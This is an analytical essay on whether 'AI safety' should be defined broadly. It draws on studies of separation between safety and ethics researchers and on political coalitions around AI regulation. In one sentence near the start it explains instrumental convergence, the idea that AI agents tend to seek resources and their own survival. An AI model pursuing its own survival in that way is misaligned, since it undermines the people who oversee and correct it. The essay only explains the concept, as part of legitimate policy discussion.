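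Some researchers may stay away from AI safety because they haven't encountered the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, or people who find the subject unconvincing may not read about it. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a good introductory course might recruit more of these researchers than a new definition would.

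People who try to enter the field often do so because of catastrophic risk. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article on a forum for effective altruists, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety and 7 people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. The professionals' motives included concern about existential and catastrophic risk and a wish to use their experience on problems that matter. They had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government, healthcare and technology. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post.

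Many of the applicants' difficulties began after they applied. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people involved in hiring described questions that were meant to test applicants' values but in practice tested whether they knew the community's vocabulary and had attended its events. Three organisations said they had trouble judging credentials from outside the community. These interviews leave out people put off by the narrow message, because those people would not have applied. But the interviews do suggest that organisations could bring in more outside expertise by changing how they hire, however they define "safety".

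A British grant programme shows that a narrow remit can attract applicants from many fields. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, funds research on the risks from misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. In its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, the institute said it wanted researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". Its research agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, groups questions by discipline so that a mathematician or an economist can easily find the relevant ones. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute chose 60 projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics.

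The programme had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the money probably mattered more to applicants than the definition of AI safety. The institute's figures do not show how many applicants were new to the subject, and a broader call with the same money might have drawn more. A funder could isolate the effect of the label by sending the same call to two randomly chosen groups of researchers, using a broad name for one group and a narrow name for the other. None of the studies described here did this.

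### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

A broad definition might still help if it led people who already study AI's harms to work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how often they do. It appeared in the 2026 proceedings of a conference run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which brings the safety and ethics communities together. The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Keyword lists and then a language model narrowed these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. Each author counted as "pure safety", "pure ethics" or "mixed", based on the keywords their papers matched.

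Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations, measured by co-authorship, were between authors from the same community. The corresponding figures were 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages are consistent if the calculation excludes every collaboration that involves a mixed author. On that reading, of every 100 remaining collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. If these authors had chosen partners at random, about half of the collaborations would have joined a safety author and an ethics author.

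Authors who stick to one subject tend to work with others who stick to the same subject. But 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, so the field looks much less divided than the headline suggests. Some of them may barely qualify as mixed, since one paper that matches a keyword from the other list is enough.

The study's other numbers also point to a moderate separation. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so most of this reliance on a few people arises because they write papers with many others. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected through co-authors, compared with an expected 21.5%. Co-authorship misses people who read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

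Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how far AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with the other field. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from two ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints. They used a language model to score each paper and checked 272 of the scores by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without really combining them, 59 tried to connect the fields while taking their disagreements seriously, and 32 attacked the other side. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

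Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot measure intent. A paper on a faster way to test image classifiers will score as disengaged because it is about something else. The 59 papers that connect the fields are more useful evidence, since their topics show where the two kinds of expertise combine.

### What a shared name adds to shared methods

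Reward modelling is one method that has spread from safety research into ethics research. People compare a system's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the system to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Safety researchers developed such methods to make systems do what people want. Ethics researchers ask which people, and what should happen when their values conflict. The two kinds of expertise complement each other because the technique relies on people's judgements, and choosing whose judgements to use is a moral and political decision. Reward modelling features in 15 of the 59 connecting papers, or about a quarter, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones.

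Adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them, has hardly connected with ethics research. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, but none of the 59 connecting papers do. Much of this work is mathematical and doesn't depend on whom the model might harm, so a specialist can make progress without knowing about discrimination. Ethics researchers' expertise becomes relevant when a safeguard affects some people more than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language in a model can bias its predictions against marginalised groups, which a team measuring only toxicity would miss.

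Both examples suggest that people combine their expertise when a problem requires it. The field's name could still matter if it affected whether they were willing to talk to each other. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) examines the hostility between AI ethics researchers and people worried about extinction. One dispute was over the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Some researchers who studied existing harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative ones. The paper reports that ethics researchers complain of money and talent going to remote risks, while people worried about extinction complain that their arguments are dismissed as hype or religion.

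Political scientists have found that conflict is more likely to become destructive when people sort themselves into two groups with opposing views on everything. Each side then stereotypes the other more easily, and fewer people publicly agree with their opponents on any point. Bristow and colleagues fear that this is happening in AI, although they think the two camps are largely a caricature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) warns against assuming that one side is less ethical than the other, or that money and rivalry fully explain the dispute.

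At AIES, an AI ethics conference, Bristow and colleagues proposed "broad church" collaboration in 2024 as one of five remedies. People from different disciplines and backgrounds would work together on solutions that address the full range of concerns. Their examples include open letters on protecting independent researchers who test AI systems and on restricting deepfakes made without consent. Signatories did not have to agree on what "AI safety" means. But Bristow and colleagues also object to using "safety" only for extinction, because it implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Researchers who hear the word used that way may be less willing to cooperate, so a broad definition could at least remove that source of irritation.

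The IASEAI conference gives some idea of what happens after people accept a shared name. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruited mainly through the conference's 2026 meeting. Most of the 93 said they worked in more than one area. Even so, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those who studied governance or AI's place in society, and had a weaker preference for research with human participants, such as interviews and user experiments. One interviewee said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that attempts to bring the groups together "didn't quite work this year".

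Bo and colleagues asked what hindered research with human participants, and respondents put lack of time first, then lack of funding, then difficulty finding participants. One interviewee had lost a grant and could not run a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some students' supervisors discouraged research with human participants. Changing the definition of AI safety would not remove any of these obstacles, although it might help indirectly if it persuaded a funder to pay for more expensive studies. Most respondents had chosen to attend a conference on both safety and ethics, so cooperation may well be rarer elsewhere.

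Proposals for joint research try to deal with these problems more directly. *Mind the Gap!* recommends benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. It also suggests using safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model to audit it for bias, and using ethics researchers' methods of consulting affected people to decide which values a system should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list five topics that need both kinds of expertise:

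- what evaluations of AI systems can actually prove
- how safeguards interfere with one another
- how open powerful models should be
- what happens when many AI systems interact
- how public oversight could restrain competition between developers

A team could take up any of these without first settling whether "AI safety" includes biased lending.

*Mind the Gap!* goes further and calls for conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. This would directly increase the co-authorship that the study measured, but some of the partnerships could be in name only. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers include human participants superficially to make a study look more valid. A technical team that needed a social scientist as a co-author could include one just as superficially.

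## Does a broad term build a stronger alliance?

Some supporters of a broad definition of "AI safety" hope that a term covering everyone's worries will draw more people into a political alliance. Two researchers can write a paper together without agreeing on what the term means, but an alliance has to attract many people who will never read the paper.

### How a vague word can hold people together

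Critch developed the idea of a conflationary alliance by studying the word "consciousness". *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* describes about thirty conversations that Critch had between 2008 and 2018, nearly all with people who said they were conscious. Critch pressed them to describe what they were detecting in themselves without using synonyms such as "awareness". Their answers included introspection, pleasure and pain, a sense of purpose, knowing where their limbs were, and being awake. Almost all valued whatever they had described, and most seemed surprised when Critch told them what other people had said.

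Critch thinks large alliances can form around such a word, roughly as follows:

1. Several groups value different things, and each group calls its own thing X.
2. Someone says that X is important. Every group agrees, because each has its own meaning in mind.
3. The groups start to work together. Their alliance is larger than any that a single precise meaning would have attracted, so it grows because of the confusion.
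4. Someone asks what X means. A clear answer would split the alliance into factions, so members resist the question, either deliberately or out of habit.
5. Alliances that resist the question last longer, and their vague words last with them.

Critch says "safety" may also work this way but does not argue the case. Political scientists have noticed something similar in "sustainability" and "solidarity", which campaigners have used to win over groups with otherwise different interests.

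The conversations are evidence for only the first two steps. Critch took few notes, reports the answers from memory, and illustrates the resistance to clarification with invented dialogues. "Safety" also doesn't fit the fourth step well. Yudkowsky and Nelson argued about its meaning in the press, and academics write whole papers on the question, so nobody is effectively preventing clarification. The word has stayed vague mainly in official documents such as the 2023 executive order.

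In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch describes a continual tension between clarifying the word an alliance shares and preserving the feeling that everyone is on the same team. Critch is still open to building such alliances, but only when willing to say something like "Many people here might mean a different thing by X", and to add that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously.

At a rally for AI safety, a speaker could meet this condition by saying that some people had come because a chatbot hurt their child and others because they feared extinction. The alliance might lose some members, since a parent who learns that half the crowd is worried about superintelligence may go home. But if most people stay, something other than the shared term must be keeping them there, such as a common opponent or a law they all want. Meeting Critch's condition is a courtesy, but it also tests whether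 the alliance could survive the question in step 4.

### The argument from a common opponent

Some advocates of a broad alliance think it has an obvious common opponent in the handful of companies that decide which AI systems to build and release. Those decisions affect nearly everyone and get very little oversight. On this view, people can oppose the companies together without agreeing on how capable AI will become. People who see today's systems as crude text predictors can object that the companies use visions of superintelligence to excuse the harm that bad products do now, while people who think superintelligence is close can object that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives. The remedies are much the same in both cases: slowing or stopping the research, controlling access to computing power, enforcing competition law and making companies liable for what their models produce.

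These advocates also think each camp has something to offer the other. AI ethics researchers have been better at deflating hype, while people worried about extinction bring urgency and a habit of preparing for systems that do not exist yet. The advocates cite the precedent of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), which a much smaller coalition held back for a decade. That is encouraging, but solar geoengineering, unlike AI, had no mass market of customers to defend it.

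The argument for a broad alliance works best for harms that come from the leading developers. The same company might release a chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression and later build a system that nobody can control. The argument works less well for a biased hiring tool, which an employer can build from a simple statistical model without any help from a frontier laboratory. The remedies can also conflict. Breaking up a dominant AI company would please people who fear concentrated power, but it might alarm people who think more competitors would mean a more reckless race.

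A common opponent is a reason to form a broad alliance, but not to define "AI safety" broadly. Someone who accepts the case for an alliance could join a union's campaign against an AI company and still use "AI safety" only for extinction risk.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes another basis for cooperation between people concerned with AI's near-term effects and those concerned with its long-term effects. It takes from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling their deeper disagreements. Such agreements suit urgent problems where nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute soon. The paper gives the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

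One of their proposed areas for cooperation is regulating tools that let authorities control what citizens see and believe. People worried about surveillance want such rules to protect privacy and independence now. People who think about the distant future fear that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones. Both could support the same law and state their reasons publicly without endangering the agreement. Members of a conflationary alliance, by contrast, share a word and may not realise that they disagree.

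Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be brittle. Allies who have never discussed their reasons cannot tell which new question will divide them. If they settle quickly on one policy, they may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. Stix and Maas most fear an agreement on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which would discourage open argument about principles without producing any policy. Such an agreement is more or less a conflationary alliance, with "responsible" as the vague word.

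Stix and Maas's historical cases favour cooperation. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete policy goals, and their work prepared the way for the 1972 arms control treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to shape policy. These are only about three cases that suit the argument, but political scientists have also studied alliances in larger samples.

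In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk examined lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Junk explains that unlikely partners, such as businesses and charities, find it hard to work together and risk their reputations by doing so, but they can show policymakers that different interests agree. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of teaching materials for political science, diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues and homogeneous ones on obscure issues.

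Maraam Dwidar studied joint comments on nearly 350 rules that American federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. The Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) reports that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan coalitions. Coalitions also had more influence when an issue attracted little attention. Junk's and Dwidar's findings on attention may differ because lobbying over a public controversy is different from sending technical comments to an agency. In both studies, the coalitions had a position on a specific policy, so the results suggest that unlikely allies can be effective but provide little evidence about whether a vague word helps to unite them.

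### Leicht's case against a popular movement

By 2025, some people worried about extinction had decided that quiet work with officials was failing and that they needed a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that one would do more harm than good. He expected it to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, because arguments about loss of control had never caught on as a political platform. The movement would therefore be a broad alliance even if its founders defined "AI safety" narrowly.

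Movements hold people together with specific demands, but Leicht thinks nobody yet knows which AI policies will be useful. The best policies change as the technology does. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its demand would have been unworkable two years later. Experts can quietly drop an outdated proposal, but a movement's members may see the change as betrayal. Smaller measures that remain useful, such as protection for whistleblowers, are unlikely to draw large protests. Leicht points to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one demand but could not easily have moved them to another.

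Reduced extinction risk is also invisible. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and still show they are pursuing the same goal. No such count exists for a catastrophe that has not happened. Some apparent victories may even be harmful. If a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally, the public may feel safer while the danger grows. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab explains that climate campaigners have an advantage here. Their groups use very different tactics, but all want to slow and reverse warming, and anyone can look up the temperature.

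More familiar causes can easily take over a movement that has no stable demand and no visible measure of success. Members who joined out of anger at technology companies, or out of concern about bias or the environment, will have simpler demands that are easier to meet. Politicians can then respond to the general wish for AI regulation with laws that do nothing about catastrophe. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, and gave the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example.

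Leicht also fears that organisers would undermine the support they already have. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because the public opposition looked genuine. Once funders try to build a movement, critics can dismiss even spontaneous anger as manufactured. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article about groups linked to effective altruism, makes this accusation and calls "safety" "the most elastic word in Washington". Leicht would prefer a variety of organisations, each speaking for a narrower constituency.

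### Replies to Leicht

The main reply is that people worried about extinction are too few to win alone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (people outside the AI world) describes a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It also cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The poll suggests that measures against extinction risk might never get into legislation without the other causes that Leicht worries will push them out.

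Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape the result. McCoy said people worried about extinction cannot match the industry's money unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned with extinction but wants campaigners to take "side roads" to reach that topic. With an Ohio father, for example, Sherman would start with worries about AI at work, the data centre going up behind the local school, and the fact that nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT.

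These replies make a good case that a broad coalition could gain power, but a weaker one that it would pursue the right demands. McCoy thinks that lost jobs, surveillance and extinction risk share a cause, namely billionaires who answer to nobody. Many people could agree and still be satisfied with a tax on AI profits, which would leave the technology as dangerous as before. Leicht's Brexit example is also mixed, because much of the Leave coalition later regrouped around the same leader, who told them that elites had thwarted Brexit. This suggests that movements can survive a change of demands, especially if they have someone to blame, but it doesn't show that the new demand will be the right one.

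Leicht returned to the subject in 2026, when campaigners were calling for a pause in AI development. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argued that nearly every other partner in a coalition for a pause has a bigger lobby and more voters than people worried about catastrophe, so when the partners have to compromise, they will drop the demands that only those people want. The coalition might win a domestic pause, for example, but not the international treaty that would stop development from moving abroad.

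*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that an anti-AI movement is forming whether Leicht likes it or not, so people worried about extinction should join it and try to steer it. In the comments, Leicht agreed that the movement would happen anyway but doubted that they could steer it precisely enough, since they might have enough influence to damage their own cause but not enough to secure a difficult demand such as a treaty. The reply dismisses this because their influence would have to fall within a very narrow range. How much control a small partner needs depends on how exact the policy has to be. It needs little if almost any slowdown helps, but much more if a slowdown in one country merely moves the work to another, as Leicht expects.

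A march in London in February 2026 was a small test of a broad alliance. PauseAI, which wants to pause the development of the most powerful systems, organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with present harms. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, about 300 people took part at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The environment was one of the most common concerns, and some marchers were illustrators who feared that AI would replace them. *One Year of PauseAI UK* judges the march a great success in building a coalition and reports that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. That would mean about 150 people came from PauseAI, still several times its earlier turnout. Some of the growth may have come from rising public concern rather than the alliance.

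The organisers treated "safety" as one concern among several rather than relying on a broad meaning of the word. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they had different concerns, "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity", but had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down. Fournes acknowledged the differences openly, much as Critch recommends, and the marchers could still chant together, though they did not have to agree on a bill.

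### Three groups and three bills

Suppose a child-safety charity, a labour union and a group focused on extinction start a campaign with the slogan "Congress must act on AI safety". Their petition gets far more signatures than any of them could collect alone. A senator then shows them three bills and asks which they want.

The Chatbot Bill makes companies check users' ages, bans sexual conversations with children and requires a proper response when a user talks about suicide. The Release Bill stops companies from selling a new model until a regulator has reviewed its likely effects on children and jobs, but it does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The Frontier Bill requires outside tests of the most powerful models before anyone uses them, including the developer's own staff, and lets the government halt dangerous training, but it does not mention children or jobs.

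| Bill | Child-safety charity | Labour union | Extinction-focused group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Bill | Success | Welcome, but does nothing for members' jobs | Welcome, but barely affects extinction risk |
| Release Bill | Success | Success | Failure: the most dangerous models may never go on sale |
| Frontier Bill | Not a success: a model that passes could still harm a child | Not a success: a model that passes could still replace workers | Success |

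Congress could call any of these the AI Safety Act. The alliance can probably survive the Chatbot Bill, since the union and the extinction-focused group lose nothing by supporting it and may expect the charity to support them in return. But the charity might leave once it has its law, and senators might feel that they have dealt with AI safety.

The Release Bill breaks the alliance. The charity and the union want to accept it, so the extinction-focused group must either publicly oppose an "AI safety" bill or endorse one it considers useless. It could ask for an amendment to cover internal models, which its partners would have no reason to refuse. But the companies would strongly resist the amendment, and they might offer to pay for retraining if the campaign dropped it. To keep supporting the amendment, the union would then have to give up retraining for its members over a danger many of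 them consider remote.

The groups could have discovered this before launching the petition if each had said what it would count as success. They might then have promised not to endorse any bill that left out another group's essential demand. Such a promise is hard to enforce when a senator needs support from only two of the three groups, and the smallest group has the least to bargain with.

A real bill has tried to satisfy many groups at once. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on new data centres that would last until the country had national safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, presents it as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity". ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable* lists subjects the safeguards would cover, including privacy, civil rights,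 workers' share of the gains, electricity prices, the environment and restrictions on exports. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* describes the text as more scattered than Sanders's message about AI safety suggests. A moratorium of this kind could solve the problem of the Release Bill, but only if Congress keeps every condition, because then no partner would get its safeguards and leave while construction remained frozen for the others.

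The bill has a broad alliance behind it, but that does not guarantee votes. Leicht notes that Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, while moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours.

The bill does include an export restriction, which Leicht had expected a coalition of this kind to trade away. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes a clause that bans sales of advanced AI chips to any country without laws to protect humanity from existential risks, protect workers and protect the environment. This counts against Leicht's prediction, although sponsors can put whatever they like in a first draft, before the hard bargaining begins. The clause is also awkward for anyone who wants an international treaty, because a country could adopt strict controls on superintelligence and still be unable to buy American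 chips if its labour laws were too weak.

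## Can a broad alliance work for a narrow demand?

Sanders's data-centre bill is designed to keep its allies by giving each of them something. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), recommend asking only for a ban on superintelligence. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, they answer people who think campaigners should also oppose AI art and robotic weapons, to simplify the message to "anti-AI". They want support for the ban from people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They encourage anyone who cares about those issues to work on them separately. They expect the coalition to fall apart if its members have to agree on a long list of loosely related questions before they can cooperate.

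Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Cold War as a precedent for opponents cooperating against a shared danger. The West and the East each considered the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. That allowed them to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and to cooperate on nonproliferation treaties. But both governments already believed that a nuclear war could destroy them, whereas many of the allies Yudkowsky and Soares need doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. A labor union that doubts this has no reason of its own to campaign for a ban, and a campaign that refuses to combine issues can't offer the union help with jobs in return.

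A shared demand therefore works best when each group already wants it. In 2025 Congress unintentionally provided one.

### Blocking the moratorium on state laws

On 14 May 2025, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a budget provision that would have overridden state and local AI laws. Five days later, civil rights and consumer protection organisations called the provision's scope "sweeping" in a joint letter to House leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). California legislators from both parties also wrote to Congress, according to a member's office (*Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, 2025). The legislators accepted that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable and wanted targeted federal regulation, but thought states should keep trying out solutions in the meantime. The EFF, a digital rights group,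 feared that the provision would freeze regulation for a decade, because Congress responds to new technology much more slowly than states do.

In *The Flood*, Leicht calls the alliance against the moratorium "almost impossibly broad". Leicht writes that in 2016 some of its members would have been at the Democratic convention and others on the editorial board of the right-wing site Breitbart News. The alliance won in the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, says Congress has now overwhelmingly rejected such proposals twice.

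When the idea of a moratorium returned in November 2025, the Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025) published a letter opposing it. The state and local laws it cited included a Tennessee law on people's voices and likenesses, Utah's rules for mental health chatbots, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, and California's SB 53, which sets safety and transparency requirements for the largest AI companies. Performers, patients, job applicants and people worried about catastrophe each stood to lose a law that addressed their concerns. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced such laws with "essentially nothing".

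The allies did not have to agree on what Congress should do instead, because defeating the moratorium left every law as it was. Passing a law is harder, because its supporters have to settle on one text and enough legislators have to prefer that text to doing nothing. The moratorium's defeat is therefore strong evidence that people with separate aims can stop a bill, but almost no evidence that they can pass one. The alliance was also broad because the moratorium would have overridden so many state laws. A bill that overrode fewer would give fewer groups a reason to fight it.

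### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a narrow demand of its own. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The institute's 2023 letter had failed to win a pause, and this time the organisers focused on systems that could outperform humans at all useful tasks.

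*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the first signatories, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The demand included no reasons, so nobody had to endorse anyone else's reasons to sign it.

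The statement also omitted most of what a law would need. A regulator would have to decide in advance which training runs might produce superintelligence, and someone would have to judge when scientists had reached a consensus. The statement did not specify who should enforce the ban or what should happen if another country ignored it. Bannon and Rice might well disagree about giving such powers to a federal agency or an international inspectorate. Still, the statement is more definite than the vague principles that worried Stix and Maas, since nobody who signed it can consistently support a race to build superintelligence.

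Public support for the ban looks broad but shallow. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But existential risk ranked last among people's concerns in the Seismic poll, and politicians have little to fear from people who favour a ban when asked but vote on other issues. The statement was also not binding, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with what Bullock calls "unprecedented cyber capabilities".

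The San Francisco protest of March 2026 used a similar approach on a smaller scale, though it was far larger than earlier American protests for AI safety, which had drawn about 25 people. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that the protest's head organiser, Michaël Trazzi, wanted a demand that AI companies' leaders and employees could support, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. His campaign asks each company to pause if all the others do. It left out the details of how a pause would work, which helped bring people together. Even a narrow demand can therefore hide disagreements, much as the shared word does in a conflationary alliance.

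### A declaration with 33 principles

The Future of Life Institute's next project was much broader. The institute invited about 90 people to a meeting in New Orleans, which the agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), dates to 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry, because Emilia Javorsky of the institute had seen corporate interests come to dominate other conferences.

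The declaration, which the institute published on 4 March, has 33 principles. They include the ban on superintelligence, but also labels for AI-generated content, rights over personal data, tests of whether chatbots make users suicidal, and criminal penalties for some executives. At least 94% of those at the meeting approved each principle. The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

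Yudkowsky and Soares would expect trouble for a coalition that combines its position on superintelligence with 32 others. But the longer list did not deter these organisations, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares both work, endorsed it as an individual. The more serious doubt is whether signing commits anyone to much. The coalition's shared label, "pro-human", is even vaguer than "safety", and a free-market conservative and a socialist can both agree that people should share broadly in AI's benefits and then write opposite tax laws. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

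Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped to draft the declaration. She told Nguyen that teachers could push lawmakers only so far on child safety by themselves, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined in. The institute was already running an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, to reach ordinary voters. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the campaign launched on 9 February with a budget of up to $8 million, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

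The institute's charitable status prevents it from endorsing candidates, and Nguyen found it unclear how the movement would affect elections. More than 650 people came to a follow-up assembly in Washington, according to the Future of Life Institute. The campaign had shown it could gather allies and reach voters, but it had not yet asked those allies to accept a compromise. In June, some allies had to respond to a draft law.

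### Can the alliance trade preemption for safety rules?

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license the auditors. In return, the act would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) stressed that state attorneys general would share in enforcing the new rules. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) explains that the federal government could freeze any state's lawsuit by filing its own.

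Weingarten and the president of a flight attendants' union answered with a "hard no". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". Gizmodo reports that the consumer group Public Citizen listed harms the draft did not address, including algorithmic discrimination, fraud, AI companions and deepfakes. In Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, the prominent AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements and joined Public Citizen, the youth-led group Encode and others in collecting thousands of petitions against preemption. The teachers' federation, the Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen and Encode, which have all signed the Pro-Human declaration, could still act together, but once again to stop a bill.

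Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the safety groups rejected it for two reasons. They believed public concern about AI would keep growing and bring better offers, so they wanted to defeat early deals quickly. They had also committed themselves to the alliance against the moratorium, whose members agree on little else. In Leicht's view, most of those members, including child-safety groups, unions and populists, would never give up state laws in return for rules that cover only catastrophic risk. Leicht also fears that legislators who saw what happened to Trahan will be less willing to propose compromises.

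The argument depends on who holds the power to block preemption. The technology industry has reason to accept federal safety rules in exchange for preemption only while the alliance can block preemption that comes without them. Safety groups supply a small part of that power, and the partners who supply the rest have little interest in audits of frontier models. If the safety groups accept a deal alone, they may lose their partners and still be unable to deliver the votes.

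Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, offers a more hopeful explanation of the opposition, which is that nobody could be sure which laws the draft would override. Trahan's office thought they would include a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data, which is not a law about catastrophic risk. Bullock considers a "one-to-one" exchange reasonable, in which strong federal rules on catastrophic risk replace only the state laws on that subject in California, New York and Illinois. Safety groups would then be trading away only laws that they cared about themselves. If the draft clearly did this, Bullock expects that most safety groups and several other opponents, including child-safety advocates, would support it or stay neutral.

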